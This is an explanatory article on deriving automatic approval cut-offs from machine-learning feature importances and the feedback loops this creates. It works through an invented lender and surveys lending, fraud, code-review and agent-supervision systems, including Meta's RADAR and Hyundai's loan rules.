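# Automatic approval thresholds set from model feature importances, and the feedback loops they create

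## What does it mean to set an approval threshold from feature importances?

An automatic approval system decides whether to grant a request without a person reviewing each case. The request may be for a loan, an insurance payout or a change to a company's software. Most of these systems use a statistical model trained on past cases. The model takes in *features*, which are individual inputs such as an applicant's income or the size of a code change, and returns a *score*, which is an estimate such as the chance that the borrower will default. An *approval threshold* is the value at which automatic approval stops. It can apply to the score or to a single feature, and in an ordinary system people choose it.

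In the less common system described here, the model also helps to choose the cut-off. Each time engineers retrain the model, they compute *feature importances*, which measure how much the model relies on each feature across many cases, and a formula turns these into new cut-offs. The formula tightens the limit on debt if the model has come to rely more on applicants' debts, and loosens it if the model relies on them less. The limit determines which loans the lender makes, and therefore which loans the next model can learn from.

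### The model and the policy

*Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's card-lending manual whose text dates from 2007, describes the usual way a bank scores credit card applications. An analyst takes a sample of past accounts and applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applications. The analyst looks for characteristics that separate good accounts from bad and assigns points to each possible value of those characteristics. An applicant's score is the sum of their points. The bank approves applicants who score at or above the cut-off and declines those below it, though some banks refer applicants within a band of scores to a person for review.

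Management, not the model, sets the cut-off by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the losses they bring, so a cautious bank and a bold one can run the same model with different cut-offs. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a learned function *f*, which turns features into a prediction, from a decision rule *h*, which turns the prediction into a decision, usually by comparing it with a set value. In these terms, the model is *f* and the policy is *h*, including any numbers *h* contains.

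*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, warns that a hand-set threshold may no longer be valid once the model updates on new data, and that resetting many thresholds by hand is slow and brittle. One remedy it mentions is to learn thresholds from held-out data, meaning cases kept back from training. The FDIC manual lists a similar practice, moving the cut-off to hold a target loss rate, among banks' most common adjustments. Both methods set the threshold from how cases turned out, whereas a rule based on feature importances sets it from how much the model relies on each input.

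### A lender with two features

An invented lender makes the difference easy to calculate. It knows two things about each applicant: *x*, the ratio of debt to income, and *z*, card utilisation, which is how much of the available card credit the applicant has used. Both run from 0 to 1 after scaling, with applicants spread evenly over the range, and neither carries any information about the other. The true relation is

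chance of default = 0.02 + 0.16*x* + 0.16*z*

so the safest applicant has a 2% chance of default, the riskiest 34%, and the average applicant 18%. The lender declines anyone whose *x* exceeds a cut-off *c*, which starts at 0.8. It therefore approves 80% of applicants, and 16.4% of its loans default.

The lender's model estimates the chance of default, but the lender uses that score to forecast losses, not to decide who is approved. This simplification is useful because it leaves only one way for the model to affect who gets a loan.

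Suppose first that the lender follows the banks' practice and targets a default rate of 16%. The default rate among approved applicants is 0.10 + 0.08*c*, so the lender sets *c* = 0.75. The lender can calculate this without feature importances.

### What an importance score measures

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares the three measures of feature importance that engineers commonly use. Each gives one number per feature for a whole dataset.

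*Impurity importance* belongs to models built from decision trees. A tree divides cases again and again by asking whether some feature exceeds some value, and a good split leaves two groups that are each less mixed in outcome than the group they came from. Impurity is the degree of mixing, which for numerical outcomes is the variance. The importance of a feature is

the sum, over every split on that feature, of (share of cases reaching the split) × (fall in impurity at the split)

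If a tree splits all the lender's applicants at *x* = 0.5, the lower half defaults at 14% and the upper half at 22%, and that one split cuts the variance by 0.0016. Further splits add smaller amounts. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved where the total ends up for a linear relation with independent, evenly spread features: it approaches the square of the feature's coefficient divided by 12, provided the trees stop well short of one case per leaf. For the lender that is 0.16² / 12, or about 0.0021, for each feature. (The proof assumes a numerical outcome with Gaussian noise, whereas a borrower either defaults or does not, so the figure is an idealisation.)

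*Permutation importance* works with any kind of model. The engineer shuffles one feature's column, so that each applicant receives somebody else's debt-to-income, and checks how much worse the predictions get. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this "model reliance" and define it as a ratio:

model reliance = (expected error with the feature scrambled) / (expected error without scrambling)

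A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the error. Reliance can equally well be defined as the difference between the two errors. If the lender's model has found the true formula, scrambling *x* raises the average squared error from 0.1433 to 0.1476, a difference of 0.0043 and a ratio of 1.03. The ratio is close to 1 because most of the error comes from randomness in who defaults. Even a perfect estimate of a 20% chance of default cannot identify which borrowers will default. The difference is twice the impurity figure, a relation Scornet notes for additive models with independent features.

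*Mean absolute SHAP value* is computed from SHAP values, which explain single predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The method introduces the features one at a time, records how far each one moves the expected prediction, and averages over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. For an applicant with *x* = 0.9 and *z* = 0.3, debt-to-income adds 6.4 percentage points to the average chance of default of 18% and card utilisation subtracts 3.2, giving 21.2%.

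To get from single cases to a feature importance, one drops the signs and averages. *midr* (2025), a paper on learning from black-box models, gives the standard formula, in which φ is the SHAP value of feature *j* in case *i* and *n* is the number of cases:

importance of *j* = (1/*n*) × Σ |φ*ᵢⱼ*|

For the lender this comes to 0.04 for each feature. Debt-to-income moves the average applicant's prediction by four percentage points, up or down.

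All three numbers measure how much the model's predictions or accuracy depend on a feature, but not whether high or low values of it are risky. *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) makes this point about permutation importance, which gives the strength of an association without its direction. Averaging SHAP values without their signs also loses the direction. So whoever writes a rule for moving the debt-to-income limit has to know from another source that high values are bad.

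### The adjustment rule

The three measures come in different units, so it helps to turn them into shares. Let *I* be the importance of debt-to-income divided by the sum of both features' importances. For a model trained on the full range of applicants, *I* is 0.5 by every measure (taking the difference form of permutation importance, since ratios start from 1 and would make every pair of features look nearly equal). The *adjustment rule* is then

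next *c* = *c* − *k* × (*I* − target)

The target is the share at which the lender is content to leave the cut-off unchanged. The *gain*, *k*, is how far the cut-off moves for a given change in importance. Tree software often uses "gain" to mean impurity importance, but here it always means *k*.

Let the target and *k* both be 0.5, and suppose a new model has *I* = 0.6. The cut-off falls by 0.5 × 0.1, from 0.80 to 0.75, so the lender refuses five more applicants in every hundred. Their average chance of default is 22.4%, and refusing them lowers the default rate on the remaining loans from 16.4% to 16.0%. The new cut-off matches the one the loss target gave earlier only because of the numbers chosen. With *k* = 1, the same *I* would have lowered the cut-off to 0.70, and the rule includes no loss figure that could limit the change. The cut-off stops moving only when *I* equals the target,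 and whether repeated changes bring *I* to the target depends on the gain and on how the data respond.

The cut-off also depends on which importance measure the rule uses. Suppose the coefficient on card utilisation were 0.08, half the coefficient on debt-to-income. Debt-to-income's share would be two thirds under SHAP but four fifths under impurity importance, because impurity importance squares the coefficients. The same rule would lower a cut-off of 0.80 to about 0.72 with SHAP and to 0.65 with impurity importance.

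The two measures can differ even more on real data. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025) compared SHAP values with impurity-based importances on records from a mobile network and found that they agreed on the set of leading features in only 27% of sampled cases. Engineers may still be tempted to use the impurity measure because it is faster to compute, taking about nine seconds compared with 1,488 for the SHAP values.

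Two variants of the rule also tie approval limits to feature importances. One uses the importances as weights in a points score. The lender could compute *I* × *x* + (1 − *I*) × *z* and decline anyone who scores above 0.70. The effective limit on debt-to-income then changes with *I*, even though the cutoff stays at 0.70. For an applicant with *z* = 0.45, the highest acceptable *x* is 0.95 when *I* is 0.5 and about 0.87 when *I* is 0.6. The same increase in *I* helps applicants with low debts and heavily used cards.

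The closest published method is *SHAPoint* (Meirman, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), which scores medical risk. It ranks features by mean absolute SHAP value, keeps the top few, and converts each one's SHAP contributions into points on a risk sheet. On 70,000 cardiovascular records, a sheet with three features ranked patients almost as well as the full model did (0.784 against 0.799 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But *SHAPoint* builds the sheet from a trained model and has no rule for rewriting it after each retraining.

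The other variant replaces the smooth formula with a step. The lender might set the cut-off at 0.70 when debt-to-income ranks first in importance and at 0.80 when it ranks second. This rule is easy to explain to a board, but one applicant in ten loses an approval when *I* shifts from 0.499 to 0.501. That is a drawback because importances easily vary from one training run to the next.

### Once round the loop

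With the rule in place, the lender's operation runs in a circle.

1. **Train.** The lender fits a model to loans whose outcomes it knows. A person already has a place here, since the FDIC manual describes validation before use by someone independent of the model's design.
2. **Read the importances.** Software computes *I* and gets 0.6. This step is easy to automate: Belkhiter and colleagues recomputed importances over 40 or 50 successive batches of data, with no threshold attached to the result.
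3. **Move the threshold.** The rule turns 0.6 into a new cut-off of 0.75. A person could approve or refuse the change before it takes effect, which is *per-adjustment review*. Without that review the new cut-off simply goes live.
4. **Decide.** The system declines applicants above 0.75. The lender could refer those near the line to a loan officer, but the officer would be judging applicants, and the move from 0.80 to 0.75 would never come up for judgment.
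5. **Collect outcomes.** Borrowers repay or default, and this takes time. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, concern serious delinquency over the following 24 months. Declined applicants produce no outcome at all, a gap known as *selective labels*.
6. **Retrain.** The next model learns from new loans that all have *x* at or below 0.75. As Sculley and colleagues point out, a change in the distribution of one feature can change the importance of the others, so *I* may come back different even if borrowers behave exactly as before.

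This is a *closed loop*: the model changes the policy, the policy changes the data, and the data change the next model. Retraining alone does not create one. Suppose the lender fixes *c* at 0.80 permanently and retrains every month. The policy still shapes the data, since the lender never sees a loan above 0.80, but the loop is open because no new model can change who gets a loan. Pagan and colleagues describe another open case, in which new examples enter the training data whatever the decision was. They class it as a system with memory and no feedback.

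If the lender instead used a fixed cut-off on the score, such as declining everyone with an estimated default chance above 25%, retraining the model could still change who was approved, and so change the data used to train later models. Many ordinary lending and hiring systems already contain that loop. In those systems, though, a new model affects an applicant's outcome only by changing that applicant's own estimate. Under the importance rule, the outcome can change even when the estimate doesn't. An applicant with *x* = 0.78 and *z* = 0.10 has an estimated 16.1% chance of default, which is lower than the average applicant's, and gets a loan when the cut-off is 0.80. When the cut-off moves to 0.75, the lender refuses the same applicant, with the same estimate, because the model now relies more on debt-to-income across everyone else's loans.

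## Where do such systems exist, and how much of the loop is automatic?

No public paper, patent or product manual appears to describe a working system in which feature importances alone move approval cut-offs without a person checking the change. Different companies do have parts of such a system, in different combinations, and the cases below are the closest examples.

These systems are easier to compare if the loop is split into four steps: reading the importances, changing the threshold, acting on cases and retraining the model. A step is automatic if software completes it without needing anyone to approve the result. The invented lender automates all four when it doesn't review each adjustment. Real approval systems usually act on cases automatically, since that is their purpose, and some also retrain on a schedule. They differ mostly in what causes a threshold to change and who makes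 the final decision to change it.

### Loan rules built from a model

The best-documented case in lending is Hyundai Capital Services, a South Korean finance company. Its analysts used to write approval rules by hand as a list of conditions. The company declined any applicant who met at least one condition and approved the rest. *A Submodular Optimization Approach to Accountable Loan Approval*, by Lee, Yoo and colleagues, describes the software that took over most of this work.

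The software first trains XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict which customers will fall 60 or more days behind on a loan within a year. Each path down a tree is a series of conditions, so it can serve as a rule for declining people. One path might pick out customers who have two or more months of delinquency in the past three years, use at least 90% of their card limit and owe money to three or more institutions. The software discards paths that catch too few bad customers, apply to too many or too few people, or contradict the expected direction of risk, such as a rule that would decline people for having fewer delinquencies. About 50,000 candidate rules remain. A search then builds the list one rule at a time, always adding the rule with the highest share of bad customers among the people it would newly decline.

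The thresholds inside the rules, such as the 90%, therefore come from the model, but an analyst decides how far down the list to go. The software plots the number of bad loans against the volume of lending for each possible stopping point, and the analyst picks one. The software then runs the search once more to improve the list at that setting.

Feature importance has at most an indirect influence here. A feature that the trees often split on appears in many candidate rules. Credit bureau scores and past delinquencies tended to dominate the trees, so the team left some of the strongest features out of some training runs to get more varied rules. It also kept certain items of credit history that scored low on predictive power only because they applied to few customers. Lee and colleagues also think that SHAP's explanations often misrepresent how a model works inside, and that this makes it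 a poor fit for a regulated industry.

From August to October 2021, the company tested the new rules as an override, keeping the old rules but also lending to people they rejected if the new rules accepted them. The company expected 2.54% of these extra customers to turn bad within a year, and 2.58% did, compared with 3.83% of customers approved under the old rules. Loan volume grew by 14%.

This is better evidence than most lenders have, because the override produced outcomes for people the old policy would have refused, which selective labels normally hide. However, the reported figures cover only people the new rules approved, so they do not show how well the rules choose whom to refuse. A separate test examined this using later customers whose records were not used in training. When each set of rules refused roughly 10% of applicants, the new rules caught 66% of the customers who later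 turned bad, and the analysts' rules caught 52%.

By November 2022 the new rules covered every customer segment. Every three months the software collects fresh data and builds a new list of rules from the existing stock of candidates. The team then tests the new list on past data and decides whether it should replace the current one. Once or twice a year they also rebuild the stock of candidates, which allows the rules to use new features.

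Overall delinquency fell, but it rose by 2 percentage points among customers with credit scores below 700. The company had traditionally used that group to monitor its portfolio, so the rise made it hard to win full support from risk analysts and other staff. The company responded with hybrid rules, which combine lists from separate searches, some of them using the main scores from the old hand-built strategy. Lee and colleagues do not say whether lending to the group had become unprofitable, so the analysts may have caught a real fault or may have been attached to a familiar measure. Either way, the rules changed because people were watching a measure that the software was not set up to control. An automatic check on the overall rate would have shown only an improvement.

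Fraud teams build rules from trees in much the same way. Martins, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *RIFF*, tested the idea on 3.5 million card and payment records held by Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. When each set of rules was allowed to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate transactions, their best rules caught 38% of the fraud, compared with 16% for rules tuned by experts. The researchers still expect experts to edit the rules by hand occasionally as fraud patterns change, which is one reason they want short lists.

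### Code approval at Meta

Meta has automated far more individual approvals than Hyundai has, but people still set its main threshold. Code changes at Meta are normally reviewed by a colleague of the engineer who submits them. Over a year, changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes without human review.

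A model first scores each change by how likely it is to cause harm, chiefly a production incident (a fault in a live service). The score is a percentile, so a threshold at the 25th percentile admits the safest quarter of changes. Changes that pass must also clear fixed checks and a review by a language model. The language model must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe, and a single risk signal sends the change to a person. Approved changes from AI agents then wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

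The threshold depends on who or what wrote the code. The default is the 5th percentile for human engineers and the 20th for most AI agents. Agents following certain trusted "runbooks" get the 50th. A runbook is a stored set of instructions for one type of job, such as removing unused code. It is trusted only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no incidents, Meta's engineers undid or rejected few of its changes, and it completed enough changes to make that record meaningful.

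Part of Meta's policy responds to outcomes. A runbook with a bad record loses automatic approval, even if another runbook that makes identical changes keeps it. People set the percentile, and each organisation within Meta can choose its own. One organisation has in effect switched off the risk-score test for AI agents and relies on the language model's review.

Meta relaxed the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, and RADAR's approval rate since then is 60.31%. RADAR has now reviewed 535,290 changes in total and released 331,720 of them. Engineers undo RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the incident rate is a fiftieth as high. Adams and colleagues conclude that the relaxed threshold did not make the system less safe.

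Those rates cannot support that conclusion, because RADAR selects changes that look safe, and the remaining changes include the riskiest in the company. RADAR's incident rate would be far lower than the rate for the remaining changes even if relaxing the threshold did harm.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose the safest quarter of changes causes 10 incidents per 100,000 changes and the riskier half causes 1,000. The quarter in between causes 15 with human review and 30 without it. If RADAR takes over the safer half, the changes it handles average 20 incidents per 100,000. That is one fiftieth of the rate for the other changes, the same ratio Meta reports. Yet in this example the relaxation doubled incidents among the newly admitted changes.

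A useful comparison would cover only changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, before and after the relaxation. Better still, Meta could send a random sample of these changes to human reviewers and compare the results. The published safety figures pool all 535,000 changes, and the paper gives no approval rate from before the relaxation. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and that other alterations to the system may have coincided with the new threshold. They also report that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is more direct evidence of whether dropping human review did harm, but it relies on hindsight.

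### Thresholds that software moves

SEON, a fraud-prevention company, sells software that can decide on rules without human involvement. According to SEON's product guide *AI Rule Suggestions*, updated in 2025, the software trains on each client's own transactions, sometimes several times a day, and writes rules for blocking suspicious ones. It gives each rule an accuracy score. If a rule would have affected ten past transactions, nine with the status "declined" and one with the status "approved", it scores 90%.

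By default, a person switches on SEON's rules. A client can instead choose a minimum accuracy, after which the software turns on new rules that reach it and turns off rules that fall below it. Under that setting, the software changes the policy, applies it to transactions and retrains without review. This is the closest to an unreviewed loop among the deployed systems described here, but it chooses rules by their accuracy on past cases and doesn't use feature importances.

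Accuracy has its own weakness in a closed loop, because it depends on each transaction's recorded status, and a status of "declined" doesn't prove fraud. If the transactions a rule declines keep that status, the rule's decisions will raise its accuracy. Suppose a rule has an accuracy of 80%, with eight of ten past transactions declined, and then declines ten more. Its accuracy rises to 90%, even if all ten new transactions came from honest customers. A client can avoid this by investigating declined transactions and correcting their status, but that puts people back into the loop.

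Governor, a program that supervises an AI agent, adjusts its thresholds with a statistical test. Deng (2026) ran it on an agent that carries out tasks such as software development and web research, as described in *Your Agent Has a Genome*. Governor labels each of the agent's steps as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. Its rules add a warning to the agent's instructions when a pattern passes a threshold, such as 12 exploring steps in a row. After every 50 tasks, Governor compares the success rates of tasks in which a rule triggered a warning and tasks in which it did not, using a chi-square test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. It tightens the threshold if the rule seems to help and loosens it if the rule seems to hurt.

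It is hard to tell how much of this adjustment was automatic. Deng credits the feedback loop with raising the limit on exploring steps from 8 to 12, but the difference in success rate behind that change was less than one percentage point, far too small for the test to detect in a few hundred tasks. Another rule was meant to stop tasks at 12 steps. According to Deng, Governor flagged this rule as harmful for human review, and it was then switched off. Yet all 43 tasks in which the rule fired succeeded. The stronger reason for dropping it was that 97.4% of tasks longer than 15 steps succeeded, so length was a poor sign of failure.

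The overall result is also less certain than it looks. The agent succeeded in 88.1% of 101 tasks before Governor and 94.3% of 246 tasks afterwards, while using 44% less text. Applied to those success rates, Governor's own test gives a value of about 3.1, below the 3.84 required to move a threshold. The comparison that drives the adjustments can also make a rule look helpful because it fires only in tasks that have already survived for a while. Most rules cannot fire early in a task, and the tasks that failed without any rule firing did so within their first few steps. Meta's figures have a similar selection problem. The stakes are lower for Governor than for a lending cut-off, because the agent can ignore a warning and a declined borrower has no such choice.

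Some adaptive thresholds respond to incoming cases without using any outcomes. *Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk Detection* (Swaqeeb, 2026) compared two ways of raising fraud alerts on simulated mobile payments. The fixed policy flagged payments that scored above 0.96. The adaptive policy flagged the riskiest 1% of payments in each time window, so the cut-off moved with the scores. This gives a fraud team a more predictable workload. The adaptive policy raised about half as many alerts, and a slightly smaller proportion of them were correct (69% against 73%). False alarms fell from 192 to 117, but the share of fraud caught fell from 42% to 21%.

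Swaqeeb also calculated mean absolute SHAP values, but used them only to explain the model. The payment's position in the simulated timeline was by far the most important feature. If the alert policy had followed the importances, as the lender's does, it would have given that feature the most weight.

Thresholds can also change with uncertainty about the data. In *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce*, Ogunsusi, Mezue and colleagues (2026) set cut-offs for approving, reviewing and declining a case, and made them stricter when the record was incomplete. On a public set of loan applications, this raised the share of defaulters caught from 38% to 62%, but also produced more false alarms. Their design includes a feedback loop that would update the policy from outcomes, but they left it for future work.

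Patents come no closer to the invented lender. Gaddam, Jermakyan and Joglekar (2024), in *Real-time entity anomaly detection*, a patent assigned to Visa, use a model's trust score and thresholds fixed in advance to choose which access policy applies to a request. Lewis and Bondoux, in *ADAPTIVE MACHINE LEARNING THRESHOLD*, have a second model choose the first model's threshold from two or more settings. The payments company Stripe has filed for a patent on a method that also trains two models and adjusts a threshold, to catch people testing card numbers, according to Verdict's *Stripe files patent for dynamic threshold adjustment for machine learning models*. Feature importances do not appear to set the threshold in any of the three. Patents are also weak evidence of use, since companies patent many ideas that they never put into service.

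### Importance as a trigger

Importances do prompt decisions in other settings, and in both of the clearest examples a person makes the final choice.

The example closest in form to the lender's rule concerns bank capital, the money a bank must hold against losses. Banks estimate part of it with stressed value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose under severe market conditions. In *SHARC*, Vadrevu (2026) uses SHAP values to divide this figure between predicted market falls and predicted volatility. When predicted falls account for more than 80% of the total, Vadrevu advises risk managers to reduce their positions in the markets responsible instead of relying on volatility hedges.

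Like the lender's adjustment rule, this compares a share of importance with a set value and recommends a change when the share is too high, but the signal goes to a risk manager, who can disregard it. Vadrevu has not tested whether 80% works better than some other figure, or whether banks that followed the advice would lose less. The analysis covers three imagined crises, and falling markets were the main driver in all of them, so it is unclear how well the signal would tell one crisis from another. Because a share doesn't measure size, the signal could also go off for a small capital requirement but not for a much larger one that was more evenly split.

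*FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest, the image-sharing service, that finds features the company can remove from its live recommendation models to save money. The system measures permutation importance daily. Because a feature's rank can shift a good deal from one day to the next, by default the system counts a feature as removable only if its importance stays low over a whole period and shows no upward trend.

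As a further check, the system scrambles all the candidate features together, since two features that carry the same information can each look useless when tested alone. Engineers then retrain the model without the candidates and run an A/B test for several weeks, giving some users the old model and others the new one. Staff review the results before any feature is permanently removed.

Pinterest used feature importances to choose three candidate sets for removal, of 32, 48 and 59 features, from a search model with 111. All three passed the scrambling test and the retraining. A system that acted on importance alone would have removed all 59, but removing them made a secondary measure worse in the A/B test, so Pinterest removed the set of 48 instead.

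Pinterest uses feature importance as a quick first filter, which is workable because the A/B test produces results within weeks. A lender that moved its debt-to-income limit would have to wait a year or more to see how the new loans performed. By then, monthly retraining of the model would have moved the limit a dozen times.

### The systems link by link

The table grades the main cases on the four links. For systems that do not use importances, the second column shows what they use instead.

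| System | What prompts a change | Who moves the threshold | Who acts on cases | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented lender | Feature importance | Software | Software | Automatic |
| Hyundai's loan rules, Lee and colleagues | New rules from decision trees | Software proposes, analysts choose | Software | Every three months; staff decide whether to adopt the result |
| RADAR, Adams and colleagues | Experience with the system; a 60-day record for runbooks | People set the percentile; software checks the record | Software, with a delay for objections | Not described |
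| Fraud rules, SEON | Accuracy on past transactions | Software, if the client opts in | Software | Automatic, up to several times a day |
| Governor, Deng | Success rate of past tasks | Software, with some human review | The agent, which may ignore the warning | No model to retrain; tests every 50 tasks |
| Fraud alerts, Swaqeeb | Scores in the current time window | Software | Simulation only | None |
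| SHARC, Vadrevu | SHAP share above 80% | Risk managers | Risk managers | None |
| FORTE, Arun and colleagues | Low permutation importance | No threshold; staff approve each removal | Software | Engineers retrain to test each removal |

Each step of the loop is automatic in at least one of the real systems, and joining the steps would take little new engineering. A company could compute importances each day, as Pinterest does, and use them to switch rules on and off, as SEON does with accuracy scores. Turning an importance into a cut-off would take only a few lines of code.

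Some company may already have done this. Firms have good reasons to keep approval policies private, since publishing a cut-off helps people get around it. Even firms that publish leave out a lot. Lee and colleagues disguise the features in their example rules, and Adams and colleagues withhold dates and the underlying data. The lack of a public example is therefore only weak evidence that nobody runs such a loop, but it means that anyone who proposes one has no published track record to cite.

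## Can an importance score tell a threshold where to move?

Without a track record, the case for letting importances move cut-offs has to rest on the scores themselves. To set a debt-to-income limit, a lender needs to know which applicants will lose it money. An importance score measures how much a model relies on an input, so even a perfectly accurate score wouldn't identify those applicants. Scores can also change between training runs when nothing about the borrowers has changed.

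### The cut-off that costs imply

Suppose the invented lender earns $200 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $800 on each default. If *p* is the chance of default, the expected profit on a loan is

200 × (1 − *p*) − 800 × *p* = 200 − 1,000*p*

This is positive whenever *p* is below 20%, so the lender should approve those loans and decline the rest.

The lender's only limit is on debt-to-income, so it has to judge applicants by *x* alone. Card utilisation averages 0.5, which adds 0.08 to the chance of default. Applicants with a given *x* therefore default at an average rate of 0.10 + 0.16*x*, which reaches 20% at *x* = 0.625. A cut-off of *c* = 0.625 earns the lender $31.25 per applicant, counting declined applicants as $0. The current cut-off of 0.80 earns only $28.80 because the loans between 0.625 and 0.80 lose money on average.

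Suppose a recession adds four percentage points to everyone's chance of default, raising *a* from 0.02 to 0.06. The average rate becomes 0.14 + 0.16*x*, and the right cut-off falls to 0.375. A lender that kept its cut-off at 0.80 would lose $3.20 per applicant, while one that moved it to 0.375 would still earn $11.25.

Even if the lender could measure the importances exactly, using outcomes for the full range of applicants, they would give it no reason to move the cut-off. The mean absolute SHAP value of debt-to-income is 0.04 both before and after the recession, because SHAP measures distance from the average prediction, and the average has risen along with the individual predictions. Impurity importance and the difference form of permutation importance also stay the same, since they depend only on the coefficient and on how widely the feature varies. (The ratio form falls from 1.030 to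 1.025 for both features, because outcomes have become a little more random.) The share *I* stays at its target of 0.5, so the adjustment rule does not move the cut-off.

### What importance leaves out

The recession changes the level of risk, which importance does not measure. The table compares the right cut-off with the one the rule sets after this change and three others. Each case starts from a cut-off of 0.625, with the target and the gain both at 0.5.

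| What changes | *I* | Right cut-off | Rule's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Everyone's chance of default rises by four points | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| A default costs $600 instead of $800 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.625 |
| Risk rises more steeply with debt (coefficient 0.20), average default rate unchanged | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Card utilisation matters half as much (coefficient 0.08) | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.54 |

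In ordinary times, the rule works well when risk starts to rise more steeply with debt, which is presumably the case its designers had in mind. If the same steepening happens during the recession, when the average applicant has a 22% chance of default, the right cut-off rises from 0.375 to 0.40, but the rule lowers the actual cut-off to 0.35. A steeper relation makes applicants with high debts riskier and applicants with low debts safer. The most indebted applicant the lender should approve has above-average debts in ordinary times, and so becomes riskier, but has below-average debts in the recession, and so becomes safer.

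The final row is worse, because the rule moves the limit the wrong way in ordinary times. Heavily used cards have become less risky, so the lender can accept more debt. But debt-to-income now accounts for a larger share of the total importance, so the rule tightens the limit. Lowering it to 0.54 costs the lender about $4 per applicant, while raising it to 0.875 would have gained $5. A rule based on the raw importance of debt-to-income would avoid the loss but also miss the gain, because it would leave the limit at 0.625.

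An importance score also summarizes a feature's effect over its whole range, while the right cut-off depends on the risk near one point. Suppose 10% of applicants with *x* below 0.3 default and 19% of the others do. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.038, almost the same as before, but both groups are profitable, so the lender needs no limit. Importance also doesn't show whether higher values raise or lower risk, so the rule would keep tightening a maximum even if high debts made applicants safer and the lender needed a minimum.

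Importance scores also do not show cause and effect. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) maps how a shipment's destination affected a model's prediction that it would travel by air, and states that the SHAP values do not establish a causal claim. A lender choosing among applicants as they are does not need one, since a feature that merely accompanies risk still helps to pick out safer borrowers. Causes matter once the approval threshold changes what applicants do. If high debt is only a sign of unstable work, an applicant who pays off some debt to qualify has not become a safer borrower.

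The lender can get most of the missing information from the model's estimate for each applicant. If it declined everyone with an estimate above 20%, it would earn $37.86 per applicant, more than it could with any limit on *x* alone. That policy would also adjust to the recession, because a retrained model would raise everyone's estimate by four points.

If the lender has to keep a limit on debt-to-income, it can check the default rate just below the limit. Loans with *x* between 0.75 and 0.80 default 22.4% of the time, which is above the break-even rate of 20%, so the limit should come down. But telling 22.4% from 20% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,200 loans in that band, and each needs a year or more to show whether the borrower will repay. By contrast, software can compute an existing model's importances as soon as new applications arrive.

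### Why correlated features trade places

Correlation between features is a major reason that real importances are not exact. Suppose the lender adds a third feature, monthly debt payments, which rises and falls almost exactly with debt-to-income. A model can put the whole coefficient of 0.16 on either feature or split it between them. Applicants get nearly the same scores in every case, so the data provide little reason to prefer one version.

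The adjustment rule gives these versions very different cut-offs. Suppose the lender resets the target to 0.25, which is debt-to-income's share of the importance when the two debt features count equally. If the model relies only on debt-to-income, *I* = 0.5 and the rule lowers the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.675. If it relies only on monthly payments, *I* = 0 and the rule raises the cut-off to 0.925. A quarter of all applicants score between those two cut-offs, so whether they get a loan depends on an arbitrary choice made during training.

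Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, can make such choices more lopsided. It builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to split on debt-to-income, it removes some of the signal that the two debt features share. Both features are then less useful to later trees, but debt-to-income keeps a slight edge because the remaining errors reflect how the first tree divided it. This edge builds up over hundreds of trees. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) named this effect *first-mover bias* in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*.

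*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), by the same three researchers, estimates the size of this effect. In its simplified model, trees split on the first feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as on the other, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.3. The paper's simulations gave ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the formula doesn't predict the ratio well. But even a two-to-one split of the importance would matter to the lender. The cut-off would be about 0.76 if debt-to-income came out ahead and 0.84 if monthly payments did, a difference of eight applicants in every hundred.

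### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues also prove that no way of ranking correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more. It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model that retraining might produce, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features without ties.

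The proof assumes the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two features in a correlated group, retraining can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. If debt-to-income and monthly payments are in such a group, a complete ranking must put one above the other, say debt-to-income above monthly payments. A stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But some model relies more on monthly payments, and a ranking faithful to that model must reverse the order, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

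The researchers checked the argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The proof is four lines long, and its conclusion follows almost directly from the premise, since no fixed order can match all the retrained models once they produce different orders. How much the theorem matters to a lender therefore depends on how often its own models differ in this way. The adjustment rule follows each new model, so it is unstable, and this instability affects applicants near the limit.

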